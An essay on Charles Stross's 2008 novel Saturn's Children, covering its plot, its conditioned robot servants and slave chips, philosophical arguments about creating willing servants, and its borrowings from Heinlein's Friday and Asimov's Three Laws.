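# Charles Stross's Saturn's Children (2008): robots built to obey, after human extinction

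## The novel, its world and its story

*Saturn's Children* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Charles Stross. Ace published it in the United States on 1 July 2008, and Orbit published it in Britain on 3 July. The story takes place in a solar system full of robots, two centuries after the last human died. Its narrator, Freya Nakamichi-47, is a robot designed as a sexual companion for humans, but she was activated after they had died out.

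Stross studied pharmacy and computer science and became a full-time writer in 2000. By the time of Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), seven of his novels had been nominated for the Hugo, one of the main prizes in science fiction, and three of his novellas had won it.

Stross dedicated the book to two American writers, Robert Heinlein (whose 1982 novel *Friday* is its main model) and Isaac Asimov. As Perrynomasia's *Saturn's Children* (2009) mentions, the epigraph is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern the robots in Asimov's own fiction:

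1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let a human being come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders humans give it, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. A robot must keep itself from harm, unless doing so would break the first or second law.

Each law gives way to the ones above it. The first two are about humans, so they don't apply in Freya's time, when humans are extinct. They would apply again as soon as somebody made a living human, and most of the plot comes from that possibility.

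### Why there are no humans

Stross had a practical reason for leaving people out. He told Locus, in *Charles Stross* (2008), that colonizing space is hugely expensive and achieves nothing useful, and that those who want it anyway have made it their religion. He had made this argument on his blog while working out the novel's background, probably in the June 2007 essay that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007) discussed. That left him writing a space opera about something he thought would never happen. He resolved this by deciding that "the reason space colonization is impossible is human beings". Robots don't need oxygen and can put up with journeys that take years, so a culture of robots alone could plausibly colonize space.

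Interview notes published as *Charles Stross* cover the limits of the human body in more detail. Stross estimated that, counting every place on Earth at every time in its past and future, probably less than 0.1% would suit a human. Water covers most of the surface, much of the planet is too cold, and the air has held enough oxygen for only the last 600 million years. Other planets are even less suitable. Stross also mentioned reproduction away from Earth and the retinal damage caused by long stays in space.

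The robots in the novel can make these trips, but they don't enjoy them. Reaching the outer system can take a decade or more, according to Boing Boing's review (2008), and some passengers have their limbs amputated to save mass. Others send only a recording of their personality. On one voyage Freya gets a cabin above the nuclear reactor and needs repairs when she arrives. Mass is so expensive to transport that most space-going robots now have short bodies, with the big heads and huge eyes of anime characters. Freya has human proportions, so she is twice as tall as almost everyone around her, and strangers shout "ogre" at her in the street.

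How the humans died out is much less clear. Freya doesn't know, and the reviewer at the magazine Reactor found it refreshing that the novel doesn't treat this as a puzzle to solve. The reviewer at the blog SelfAwarePatterns took the book to imply that people built machines to do all the work, retreated into private pleasures and lost interest in having children. The Boing Boing reviewer similarly wrote that humans "let themselves go extinct". In *A Posthumanist Reading of Saturn's Children by Charles Stross*, the literary scholar Berna Köseoğlu attributes the extinction to greed and self-centredness. One reader on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing suspected environmental collapse.

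That last guess looks the weakest, because the worst damage to the Earth comes after the humans have gone. According to the wiki TV Tropes, waste heat from the robots' economy sets off a runaway greenhouse effect, and the Gulf of Mexico boils. A slow decline fits the hints better, and none of these readers describes a war or a robot revolt. A commenter on the SelfAwarePatterns review complained that the robots ought to know what happened, which is a fair objection, since some of them are old enough to remember people.

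Almost all other complex life is extinct too, as the novelist Ken MacLeod notes in *Thank God it's Friday* (2009). The robots call animal cells "pink goo" and plant life "green goo", and they fear both because living cells copy themselves without anyone authorizing it.

Freya, a robot made as a companion for humans, was first switched on 61 years after they died out, though some sources say one year. The opening scene, published in Orbit's *An Extract from Saturn's Children*, takes place on the two hundredth anniversary of the extinction, which is also Freya's 139th birthday, and she gives the 61-year figure herself. The publisher's summary, Hachette UK's *Saturn's Children*, has her leaving the production line one year after the extinction, as does *Saturn's Children, by Charles Stross* (2012), a review on Ben Jeapes's website. The mistake may well have come from Stross, who gave Locus the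 one-year version a few months before the book came out.

### Lineages, sibs and soul chips

The robots call the extinct humans their Creators. The Creators never learned to write an artificial mind from scratch, so they copied the structure of the human brain, put it in a robot body and trained it over some years, much as one would raise and school a child. If the trained mind satisfied its makers, it became a template, and they copied it into as many bodies as they wanted. The training also made the template obedient, and every copy inherits that obedience. All the robots from one template form a lineage and call each other sibs.

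Freya's template is Rhea. Every copy wakes up believing she is Rhea, then takes her own name and becomes less like Rhea as she gains experiences of her own. In Freya's full name, "Nakamichi" is the manufacturer and "47" is her number in the series.

Sibs can also share memories through the soul chip, a removable record that sits in a socket at the back of the head and stores what its wearer lives through. A new chip takes a while to start recording, and months pass before older experiences begin to settle into it. Robots have two of these sockets, which Dyer-Bennet (2008), in *Book Note*, thought convenient for the plot. A robot can therefore wear a sib's chip next to her own. She then starts to remember the sib's life and can pick up the sib's skills. If she wears the chip for too long, the other personality may begin to crowd out her own.

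A dead robot can in principle be revived from its chip, but this takes an empty body of the right type and someone who cares enough to arrange it, and hardly anyone expects that. When one of Freya's lineage dies, the others recover her chip and post it from sister to sister so that each can relive the death. Freya calls this painful but necessary, and says it teaches you to notice when someone is trying to kill you. The rule behind the custom, "Live through all your deaths", came from Rhea. By the time the novel opens, many of these deaths are suicides. Freya keeps her dead sisters' chips in a case she calls her graveyard.

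A small class of robots, the aristos, owns most of the others. Freya belongs to none of them and calls herself a free woman, but she is poor and her freedom is precarious. When the novel opens, she has spent nine years on Venus in dead-end jobs, and she would need six more to save for a steerage ticket back to the Moon.

### The story

Stross opens *Saturn's Children* with Freya drunk and thinking about jumping from a balcony below a pleasure palace that floats in the upper atmosphere of Venus. Three aristos, a tall woman addressed as Domina and two dwarfs, come out and take offence at the sight of her. The Domina tells one of the dwarfs, Stone, to "deal with the trash". He attacks Freya with a mace, and in the struggle she accidentally pulls his head off. The head keeps threatening her. She digs out its soul chip and throws it into the clouds so that Stone can't pass the memory of the fight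 on to his lineage. That may not help much, since he has more than two thousand sibs and the Domina has promised her a feud.

Freya asks a friend, a jazz piano who runs an illegal bar, to find her a way off the planet. While she waits, she gets a letter of a few lines from her sib Emma, who has been silent for some six hundred days. Emma has a problem and wants help. She is writing from Eris, a dwarf planet nearly twice as far out as Pluto, where their kind normally have no reason to go. Then Freya finds a six-armed creature in her room, clutching her graveyard. She gets the case back, and the burglar escapes by blasting a hole in the outer skin of the town.

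To get away, she becomes a courier for the Jeeves Corporation, a butler service whose robots are all called Jeeves, after the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. She has to take a package from Mercury to Mars. Mercury has a city that rolls around the planet on rails, slowly enough to stay out of the full heat of the sun. In a chapter titled "Silent Movie", her enemies catch her there and tie her to the track for the city to run over, but she survives and carries on.

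The package is a black statuette of a bird of prey, as in *The Maltese Falcon*, with an egg hidden inside that Freya knows too little biology to recognise. A robot who knows more ambushes her, holds a gun to her neck and demands the sterilized male chicken with the Creators' DNA sequences in it, "the plot capon". (A capon is a castrated cockerel, and the phrase puns on "plot coupon", a mocking term for an object that characters must collect to keep a story moving.) Freya has been smuggling material for making a human being.

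Several groups want a living human, including a consortium of rich robots that is trying to recreate one. Obedience to humans is built into nearly everyone, so whoever controlled that human could give orders to the whole solar system. Reviewers describe the conspirators' motives differently. According to Gizmodo's *A Sexbot on the Run in a Posthuman Solar System*, the plan might free the slaves, and many of Freya's own lineage have found a purpose in it. The TV Tropes summary describes a power-hungry cabal that wants a pet human to use on its subjects. The Boing Boing reviewer allowed for either result, which seems right, because the same human could be used to free robots or to control them. The Pink Police oppose the consortium. Their official job is to keep the sterile Earth free of contamination until someone can bring humanity back properly, but in practice they destroy every attempt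 to do so. Freya comes to side with those who want the Creators to stay dead.

The robots who want to bring back humans don't understand them very well. One wants to build tyrannosaurs too, because so many old records show humans and dinosaurs living side by side.

During all this, Freya is wearing the soul chip of Juliette, an older and supposedly dead sib who had been involved in the same business. Juliette's adventures come back to Freya as memories and dreams, which form a second story inside the first, and Freya grows more like her. Along with her sisters' memories, she takes on some of their loves and hatreds. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Saturn's Children* notes that several versions of Juliette turn up before the end. The main love interest is Petruchio, a male sex robot, and Freya passes for a time as "the Honorable Katherine Sorico". Magda Healey, in *Saturn's Children by Charles Stross*,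 enjoyed the friction between Petruchio and a Kate "who is really a Juliette", a joke on the quarrelling couple in *The Taming of the Shrew*. The reviewer in ongoing's *Saturn's Children* (2010) put the book down for two evenings and then had trouble telling the sibs apart, and the Jeeveses too.

Freya travels from Mars to Callisto, one of Jupiter's moons, and finally to Heinleingrad, a city on Eris. Along the way, an owner named Granita has a slave chip put into Freya and gives her orders as Katherine Sorico. Freya later complains that this took five years of her life, and she suspects Granita of killing one of her sisters. She eventually pulls the chips out herself. The climax involves an auction before a large crowd, and Freya and Petruchio have to demonstrate in public what their makers built them for. After several pages of preparation, the narrator accuses the reader of voyeurism and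 declines to describe the demonstration.

Some of the rival schemes then ruin each other, and others are only set back. Freya has spent most of the book reacting to other people's plans, but in this last part she begins to make her own decisions.

There is also a villain behind the scenes, with plans to conquer the rest of civilization. Reviewers who didn't want to give the name away pointed to the title instead. Spontaneous Derivation (2008) promised that the title would haunt any reader who knew some mythology, and Healey wrote that, decoded correctly, it gives away the power behind the intrigue. Saturn is the god who ate his children, and in the Greek version of the myth his wife is Rhea. The TV Tropes summary states the ending outright: Rhea, the template whose memory the sisters honour and whose rule they live by, is still alive and dangerously insane. The book turns out to be a message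 that Freya is about to send to her sibs on Earth to warn them about Rhea.

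## How obedience works in the novel

### Human minds, trained to obey

Stross (2009) called the novel's robots "emulations of human consciousness" in *Response, Part 2*, his reply to the blog Crooked Timber's essays on his work. A copy of a human mind has no particular tendency to obey its makers, so the robots' obedience had to come from the template's upbringing.

Obedience in the novel is closer to a trait of character than to a rule that a robot looks up before acting. MacLeod wrote that Asimov's Laws had "mangled" these minds. Lewyland (2009) described the lengths needed to make artificial minds loyal as barbaric, wasteful and a return to slavery.

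The makers only had to condition each lineage once, so one course would have been enough for Stone and all his sibs. Copying also lets the obedience outlast the people who wanted it. Freya woke up already conditioned to serve a species that no longer existed. Kara.Reviews points out that nobody has removed the subservience since.

How a robot obeys depends on what its makers built it for. Freya's lineage are companions, and their obedience takes the form of love. Wrong Questions' *The 2009 Hugo Awards* (2009) describes a template designed for "complete, slavish infatuation" in the right circumstances. According to *Charles Stross, Saturn's Children* (2009), a blog review, Freya could not resist any man who found her attractive. According to SelfAwarePatterns, she would have no free will near a living human and no choice but to fall in love. Even robots who look human have a strong effect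 on her.

Love probably makes a robot obey more thoroughly than a rule would, because a robot that obeys a rule can still resent it and look for loopholes. If a human gave Freya an order, she would feel that she wanted to do it anyway, so she wouldn't want a loophole.

### Love with nobody to receive it

Freya has never met a human, but she calls humanity "my One True Love" and marks the date of its extinction as a widow might. In the opening chapter, which Orbit published as an extract, she says that a cruel joke of fate made her existence purposeless before she was switched on.

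She also uses an engineer's phrase, "a common failure mode", for what this does to her lineage. A sib becomes nostalgic, then loses any sense of purpose, and finally becomes obsessed. Birthdays and anniversaries are dangerous times. The sisters who relive a death through the soul chip recognise part of their own future in it, so the custom meant to keep them alive also keeps reminding them how they are likely to die.

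Human extinction lets Freya refuse orders, because nobody is left whom she would have to obey. But her wish to serve is as strong as before, which may be why, as Kat Hooper's review for Fantasy Literature notes, robots like her don't feel truly free even when nobody owns them. Some of the robots' devotion has turned into religion. They treat the Creators' nature and beliefs as a branch of theology, and Wrong Questions notes that Freya's feelings for humans often sound like religious ecstasy.

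### Companies, deeds and slave chips

Robots would obey humans because of their conditioning, but most of them are now slaves to other robots because of property law.

The robots still use the law their dead Creators left behind, under which a robot is property. Reactor explains that this law recognises companies but gives no rights to a person who isn't *Homo sapiens*. A robot who wants to be free therefore needs a company to act as her legal owner, and she needs to control that company herself. Freya's lineage did this. Hooper writes that Freya was once a slave and that her family bought her freedom. Rhea had told the lineage never to leave a sib as an indentured "arbeiter", the novel's word for a robot in bondage. Freya says this rule "has cost us dearly" and attributes her poverty to her freedom.

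Cory Doctorow explained in his Boing Boing review how the aristos used the same device. The Creators had made some robots empathic and others not. When the humans died out, the less empathic robots acted first. They set up shell companies to buy their own bodies from the dead and absent owners, so in effect they owned themselves. Then they seized the deeds to the other robots and used slave chips to make them obey. Doctorow doesn't say why empathy made the difference. Perhaps the robots who cared most about humans were still grieving, or were unwilling to treat other robots as goods.

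The slave chip, or slave controller, is a device fitted to a robot that makes her obey whoever owns her, and it is separate from the conditioning. Hooper says that humans fit the chips, while Doctorow says that the aristos do. Both could be true of different robots, but the aristos can certainly do it by the time of the story, since Granita has one put into Freya.

Reviewers also disagree about how many robots are slaves. Reactor says 90%, while Gizmodo says about 70% and attributes the figure to Freya's own remarks. Either way, most robots are slaves, and a free one can easily lose her freedom. When Freya tells the aristos on the balcony that she is a free woman, the Domina answers, "That can be fixed." A robot who runs out of money may have to sell herself, or someone may buy or manipulate the company that owns her.

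MacLeod wished that Stross had explained more of this legal system. The economist Brad DeLong (2009), in *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…*, offered part of the missing explanation from legal history. Medieval English law was built on ties between lords and vassals and had no obvious place for a guild or a city, so it granted such a body a charter and treated it as a single vassal. After the American Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment promised every "person" due process and the equal protection of the laws, in order to protect former slaves from their former masters. The courts then decided that companies were persons too, which gave them the same protection against the state.

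DeLong thought that the aristos had done something similar with Asimov's Second Law, which requires robots to obey humans. A robot need not obey another robot, but "it appears that robots must obey the orders of 'persons'", and the only persons left are companies, which robots own. DeLong was inferring this to fill a gap in the book. Stross replied that he hadn't known about the Fourteenth Amendment and might otherwise have "worked the irony a little bit harder". So he didn't plan the parallel, and he neither confirmed nor denied that the robots' obedience works this way.

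If conditioning made robots obey companies, as DeLong reads it, the aristos would hardly need slave chips. A weaker version of this reading fits the story better. Doctorow describes the robots as hardwired to serve humans and also their governments, which could explain why they still respect human law and the deeds issued under it. On this view, the law determines who owns a robot, and the chip makes her obey the owner.

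### What a living human could do

A living human would override all of this. According to the review on Ben Jeapes's website, every robot, including the aristos, has the Three Laws built in. If a human ordered it, aristos would have to free their slaves and free robots would have to accept a new master. A human would also legally be a person without needing a company.

Take a simple order. Somebody tells Freya to hand over her graveyard of soul chips.

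Freya can refuse an order from an aristo, because neither her conditioning nor the law obliges her to obey a stranger. Refusing may be very dangerous, since aristos are violent and hold grudges, but the only danger is retaliation. On the balcony, she talks back to the Domina and then fights.

She has to hand over the case if the order comes from an owner who has chipped her. Hooper calls the chips "loyalty-inducing", so a chip may affect what a robot wants as well as what she does, but the effect ends when the chip comes out, as it did for Freya.

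If a human orders Freya to hand over the case, she does so gladly. This obedience does not depend on a chip that could be removed, and she would not want to look for one. Of the three kinds of obedience, only this one could make her act against her sisters without leaving her angry afterwards.

Even a well-meant plan to free the slaves would therefore be risky. Robots freed by a human's order would stay free only until that human gave a different one. Spontaneous Derivation makes the related point that robots who are already independent would become slaves again around humans. Freya is one of the few independent robots.

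The plan is also risky for the conspirators, because a robot with the usual conditioning would have to obey the human she meant to use as a tool. She would need to escape her conditioning first, or else raise the human to give only the orders she wanted. In the second case, the robots would be conditioning a human much as the Creators conditioned Rhea.

### Is it wrong to make a willing servant?

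Philosophers have asked whether it would be acceptable to make a mind that wants to serve. Two of them, Stephen Petersen and Adam Bales, give opposite answers, and Freya is a useful test for both. Neither mentions her. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, was writing more than a year before the novel came out. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, takes his fictional example from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. (His paper first appeared as a working paper, and MINT's *AI Welfare*, a survey of recent research, cites it with the date 2025.)

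Petersen defends what he calls engineered robot servitude, which means building and employing non-human persons who want, by design, to do jobs that humans find unpleasant. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but he takes it to mean forcing people to work against their will, and a robot that wants to do your laundry isn't working against its will. He compares the robot to a retriever, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Letting a retriever fetch isn't cruel, and he doesn't think it would become cruel if the dog were much cleverer. He thinks of intelligence as skill in pursuing goals, and it can go with almost any goal.

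The usual objection is that if this is acceptable for robots, it should also be acceptable to engineer humans who love drudgery, which most people find repugnant. Petersen goes through the main ethical theories and argues that each one either fails to show what is wrong with engineering such humans or gives a reason that doesn't apply to robots. A follower of Aristotle, for example, could say that humans are meant to live a certain way and that it is wrong to engineer them away from it, but robots have no such natural way of life.

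The objection about engineered humans does seem to apply to Freya, who has human needs that the Creators bent towards service. Petersen's argument works best for a machine that is alien to us from the start, such as his laundry robot, which might get as much pleasure from clean clothes as a human does from sex. Stross's robots are much closer to the engineered humans.

Petersen also requires that the wish to serve be there from the beginning. He thinks it is plainly wrong to change an existing person's desires against their will. Freya meets this requirement, since she woke up with her desires in place. Rhea is a harder case because she learned to obey over years of upbringing, and whether that formed a new person or overrode an existing one depends on when she became a person. If the Creators wronged Rhea, it would be odd if copying the result removed the wrong.

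The rest of the robots' society clearly fails Petersen's conditions. He doubts that anyone can own a person of any kind, and he says that if a robot reasons its way out of wanting its task, forcing it to continue is slavery. These conditions rule out both the slave chips and the deeds of ownership, leaving only the robots' built-in love for humans to defend.

Bales objects to that. He imagines the best possible case, in which the servants are as intelligent as humans, are happy in their work, can leave, never have to do anything immoral, and have wanted to serve from the first moment. He argues that making them would still damage their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves.

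Bales argues, in part, that these servants want things only because someone else wants them. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he likes. Most people think she lacks proper self-respect, even though she has some wishes of her own and the servant has none. Schwitzgebel and Garza raise a similar worry in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* about AI designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators.

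Bales also looks at where the desire came from. All desires have causes, and parents shape their children without taking away their autonomy. The philosopher Alfred Mele offers one way to separate acceptable causes from unacceptable ones. He considers a desire compelled if its makers planted it so deeply that its owner can't in practice get rid of it. Bales finds this plausible but prefers to ask whether the maker respected the new being as an agent. Someone who designs a mind to want to satisfy the designer's own wants has treated it as a tool.

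Freya has many wishes that have nothing to do with humans, such as staying alive and looking after her sisters, so she isn't one of Bales's ideal servants. Bales allows that a mind with a wide enough range of its own desires might keep its autonomy even if it served humans to some extent. That could describe Freya as long as there are no humans. But she fails Mele's test, because she still loves humans after 139 years without them. If one appeared, her other wishes would probably matter much less to her.

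One reply to Bales is that these servants have nothing to complain about, since otherwise they would never have existed. He answers with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child only to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. Chomanski, another philosopher, argues that making willing servants may well be immoral but that criminal law should mostly allow it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile, as Freya's lineage might be.

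### What Freya's misery counts against

Freya is miserable because the people she loves are gone, so most of her unhappiness isn't evidence for Bales. If the Creators had made her a century earlier and given her to someone kind, she might have been very happy, and Petersen could have cited her as a success. Bales would have objected just as much, because his argument doesn't depend on suffering.

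Petersen considers a case like Freya's, in which somebody invents cheap disposable clothes and nobody needs laundry done any more. He says it would be wrong simply to deny the laundry robot its aims, because its makers owe it the respect due to any person. By that standard it was wrong to switch Freya on at all, because whoever did it gave her a desire that nothing could satisfy. Petersen's defence of creating robot servants depends on their being contented, so it doesn't justify creating her.

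What a robot is built to want also matters. A robot that loves clean laundry needs only dirty clothes, no matter whose they are. The Jeeveses were built as butlers, and they still have customers. Freya's makers tied her happiness to one species and gave her no way of moving on if it died out. A human widow may recover and love someone else, but Freya's lineage mostly gets worse with time. Her misery counts against this design, even if it doesn't count against Petersen's laundry robot.

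A choice Freya makes is better evidence against engineered desire. A new human would give her what she has always wanted, yet she comes to side with the robots who want the Creators to stay dead. She would rather go on missing them than meet one and lose the ability to say no. Petersen counts work as slavery when it goes against the worker's will, and the will of the Freya who makes this choice is clear enough. But a Freya who had met a human would disagree just as sincerely, and Petersen's definition doesn't settle which of them to believe. Bales can prefer the first Freya's answer because the Creators built the second's into her.

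## What the novel takes from Heinlein and Asimov

### Why late Heinlein

Stross wrote *Saturn's Children* in 2007, a hundred years after Heinlein's birth. *In Their Own Words*, a short piece Stross (2008) wrote for his British publisher, explains that he marked the anniversary by writing the sort of novel Heinlein might have written if he had been born 43 years later. Stross chose 43 because it was his own age. Subtracting it from 100 gave 57, roughly Heinlein's age when he was writing *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), which Stross considered arguably the most solid of the later books. This younger Heinlein would have known about the internet, manga and global warming, and that Venus is far too hot for the swamps and settlers of Heinlein's early novels.

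Most writers who imitate Heinlein choose his juveniles, the adventure stories for teenagers that he wrote mainly in the 1950s. Stross called these books the "gateway drug" that got such writers hooked on science fiction. In a 2007 Locus discussion, the critic Gary Wolfe was scathing about Jerry Pournelle's and Charles Sheffield's attempts at imitating them. Stross told Locus the following year that he wasn't convinced the juveniles were Heinlein's best work. He thought the later novels were flawed and needed much more editing, but took on deeper and more complicated subjects. The 2009 blog review *And there’s a pair of chibi ninjas on my tail* quotes a ruder version of this view, apparently also from Stross, in which the older Heinlein is the more interesting writer despite his fetishes and political rants.

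Stross also had a commercial reason for turning to Heinlein. He wanted to write *Halting State*, a Scottish police novel about online gaming, told in the second person. His publishers were doubtful and agreed only on condition that he also write a bankable space opera, and Heinlein looked like the most bankable model in his centenary year. MacLeod remembered Stross pointing out that Heinlein's late novels were the ones that reached the best-seller lists, and that each had a good novel inside it "screaming to get out".

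Stross developed the heroine from a joke about Heinlein's late novels. He told Locus that a proper one must have a red-headed heroine with a nipple that goes "spung", a sound effect from *The Number of the Beast* (1980). He wondered what could make a nipple do that and settled on a faulty pressure valve, which made her a robot, and specifically a sex robot. Heinlein's protagonists also start out with something wrong in their lives, so Stross decided that her problem was that there were no humans left to sleep with. The absence of humans also fit his view that the solar system could be colonized only without them.

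### Friday and Freya

The narrator of Heinlein's *Friday* (1982) is an "artificial person", a woman whom genetic engineers designed in a Detroit laboratory. She grew up in a crèche, and she likes to say that her mother was a test tube and her father a knife. She is stronger and faster than other people and immune to cancer. She hides all this, because the law treats artificial persons as goods and denies them citizenship. In her world, North America has broken up into small countries, and corporations are powerful enough to fight wars and destroy cities.

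Friday is a secret courier for a private intelligence organization run by a man she calls Boss. At the start of the book, enemies capture, torture and rape her, but they do not find the data hidden in her body. After she recovers, she visits her group marriage in New Zealand, which she has paid a lot of money into. During a quarrel about a relative's marriage to a Tongan, she reveals that she is artificial, and the family throws her out and keeps her share. Later Boss dies, leaving her money that she may spend only on emigrating from Earth. She takes one more courier job, on a starship, and comes to suspect that her employers will kill her afterward. She escapes to a frontier planet called Botany Bay and settles down with a new family. By the end she is secretary of the town council and runs a troop of Girl Scouts.

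In *The Problem of Belonging in Robert A. Heinlein’s Friday*, Elhefnawy (2006) argues that Friday's wish to belong somewhere connects her adventures. Every group she looks to join on Earth fails her. Marriages have become contracts, people change jobs too often to make friends, and countries are falling apart. Botany Bay works because it is 140 light years away, few people live there, and nobody asks about your parents.

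MacLeod calls Heinlein's *Friday* the "legacy text" for Stross's novel. The critic Farah Mendlesohn coined the term by analogy with legacy code, old software that later programmers have to work with. Stross reuses a lot of *Friday*. Like Heinlein's heroine, Freya is an artificial woman who tells her own story, works as a courier for a secretive organization and carries contraband in her abdomen. Both women travel under false names and spend most of their time escaping from one crisis into the next. Heinlein's artificial persons include a worker with four arms and a "kobold dwarf", and Stross's robots include vicious dwarfs and a burglar with six arms.

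Freya's name is part of the homage too. The review on Ben Jeapes's website takes it as a nod to one of Heinlein's heroines, probably Friday, since the weekday is named after the Norse goddess Frigg, whom people often confuse with Freya. The American publisher gave the book a pin-up cover, which Sauve, in *Saturn's Children, Charles Stross*, recognised as a blatant reference to Michael Whelan's cover for *Friday*. According to a commenter on MacLeod's essay, Stross blogged "in some anguish" when he first saw the cover.

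Stross also reversed several elements of *Friday*. Friday looks like everyone else, and even experts can't tell that she is artificial, while Freya looks human in a society where that makes her a freak. Friday has no relatives, and she doubts that anyone would fight and die for the company that makes artificial persons. Freya has a lineage of sisters who remember one another's lives, and their presence is part of what is wearing her down.

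For MacLeod, the main difference between them is what each woman lacks. Friday is human but hardly anyone will admit it, while Freya, who isn't human and doesn't claim to be, loves a humanity that is extinct. MacLeod calls Freya's anguish "more intractable", and the plots support this. Friday's trouble comes from other people's prejudice, so she can escape it by moving somewhere people don't share it. Freya carries her trouble with her, and she has already tried moving. In a longer extract from the first chapter, on the book site Lovereading, she says that she came to Venus hoping for a fresh start and never made one.

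Moving further out doesn't help Freya either. Botany Bay lacks the institutions that hurt Friday, but in Stross's solar system slavery has spread as far as the robots have, and Freya receives her slave chip on the journey outward. A robot who belongs somewhere in this society is usually owned by someone, so the belonging that Friday wants most would be a threat if an aristo promised it to Freya.

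Freya has at least as much in common with some minor figures in Heinlein's book as she does with Friday. Elhefnawy notes that the world of *Friday* also contains self-aware computers and humanoid robots, which aren't human, and that a "psychological crisis" cripples and destroys them. Friday worries about whether she is human, but Boss considers this a neurotic weakness and tells her she is as human as Eve. Freya's suicidal sisters are closer to the broken machines than to Friday. Stross's novel reads at times like *Friday* told by one of these machines, though he hasn't said that he took the idea from there.

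Stross borrowed from other Heinlein novels too. In *I Will Fear No Evil* (1970), surgeons transplant an old billionaire's brain into the body of his young secretary, and he finds that her personality is still there and talks to him. Freya has a similar experience when she wears Juliette's soul chip and her body holds two women's memories. Heinlein's pair talk at length and get on well, but Freya mostly can't answer Juliette and has reason to worry about which of them she will be afterwards. Simon's Book Blog also spotted references to the short story "The Green Hills of Earth" and to *The Number of the Beast*. Sauve compared Freya's tour of the planets to *The Cat Who Walks Through Walls*.

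### The Three Laws with nobody to protect

Stross dedicated the book to Heinlein and Asimov. In *Where are Asimov's children*, the game designer Raph Koster described it as Asimov's ideas "in Heinleinian dress". That division seems fair. According to Simon's Book Blog, Heinlein never took much interest in robots, and his thinking machines are mostly big, immobile computers that run a ship or a city. Asimov, by contrast, wrote about the limits that makers build into a robot's mind.

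Asimov got his plots by making the Laws conflict. In "Runaround" (1942), for example, which he later included in *I, Robot* (1950), two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. One casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. When Speedy doesn't come back, the men go to look and find it running in circles around the pool, babbling Gilbert and Sullivan.

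The men work out what has gone wrong. Something near the pool could destroy Speedy. Robots like Speedy are expensive, so the manufacturer gave this one an unusually strong Third Law, which tells it to protect itself. The order was casual, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, has only a weak effect. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the order, then backs away until the order outweighs the danger, and so it ends up circling at the distance where the two are equal. Finally, one of the men walks out into heat that would kill him. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, and it outweighs the other two, so Speedy rescues him.

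Asimov tells "Runaround" from the point of view of two engineers diagnosing a robot, Speedy, and leaves out any feelings it may have. Stross makes a robot the narrator, and she experiences obedience as love and, now that the Creators are gone, as grief.

With no humans, the conflict in "Runaround" can't happen, and only the Third Law still applies. It ought to make Freya protect her own life, yet she begins the book close to suicide. She calls her reluctance to die "a flaw in my character" and says she inherited it from Rhea. Rhea's rule and a good deal of stubbornness seem to keep her alive, and neither is much like a law of robotics.

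The Laws also have a gap that didn't matter much while humans were around. They protect humans and keep a robot from harming itself, but they don't stop one robot from hurting another. Stone can swing his mace at Freya, and an aristo can buy her, without breaking any of the three. Spontaneous Derivation jokes that the difference between robot and human psychology in the novel is "Asimov's fault", and a fair share of the cruelty could be his fault too.

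A second gap may explain how the Pink Police can destroy every attempt to make a human, even though robots must not let humans come to harm. Read strictly, the First Law protects only humans who exist, so stopping someone from making one doesn't injure anybody. A robot could therefore work hard to keep the Creators extinct and, if she failed, still have to obey the first one she met. Asimov's engineers spent their time finding loopholes like this, but Stross leaves the reader to work it out.

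MacLeod enjoyed a running joke about robot religion that also recalls Asimov. The robots argue about evolution and intelligent design. Those who believe in design have the blueprints and purchase orders, while those who believe in evolution have only ancient texts from the Creators. In Asimov's "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station concludes that humans are too feeble to have built it. Stross's robots don't share that doubt.

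### The title and some smaller allusions

The Jeeves Corporation can be read as more than a passing joke. In Wodehouse's stories, the valet Jeeves is far cleverer than his employer, Bertie Wooster, and runs his life. In Stross's novel, the human employers are extinct and their robot servants are still in business. Replying to another of the Crooked Timber essays, Stross called Jeeves and Wooster "splendidly obsolescent" and suggested that comedy might be the only possible response to humans becoming obsolete.

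The bird statuette is more of a joke. In Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon*, people lie and kill for a black bird that turns out to be a fake. MacLeod felt "an apologetic authorial nudge" when the statuette appeared, as though Stross were admitting that he needed an object for everyone to chase. Stross told Koster that few readers get the pun about the chicken. Simon's Book Blog also noticed a reference to George Orwell's *1984*, and in the opening chapter the jazz piano greets Freya's bad news with "Ungood", a word from Newspeak, the official language in Orwell's novel.

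The title has more than one meaning. In the myth, Saturn swallows his children because of a prophecy that one of them will overthrow him, as he overthrew his own father. His wife Rhea saves the youngest, Jupiter, by giving Saturn a stone to swallow instead. Simon's Book Blog connects the myth with robots replacing humanity, though the robots didn't have to overthrow anyone. The novel also reverses Rhea's role, making her the parent who threatens Freya and her sisters.

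Stross pointed to a political meaning in the title, which he said plays on an earlier book by "a noted British libertarian/conservative ideologue". He didn't name the book, but he must have meant *Saturn's Children* (1995) by Alan Duncan, a Conservative member of parliament, and Dominic Hobson. Its subtitle is *How the State Devours Liberty, Prosperity and Virtue*, so the state is Saturn and its citizens are the children. Stross said his own novel might look at first like a libertarian utopia whose makers had engineered the right sort of libertarians to live in it. His robots have plenty of companies, contracts and property rights, but most of them are slaves of private owners rather than of the state.

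### Tribute or criticism?

Readers have found both homage and satire in the novel. *Saturn's Children as a commentary on Heinlein* (2009), by elemming, quotes the reviewer Steve Davidson, who called the book a "homage/send-up". Lunabase's review describes it as a fond nod to Heinlein and Asimov that also dissects Asimov's Laws and Heinlein's libertarianism. In his description for Orbit, Stross called the novel an adventure, a romance and a "cautionary tale", and added that it doesn't take its source material too seriously, which is consistent with either view.

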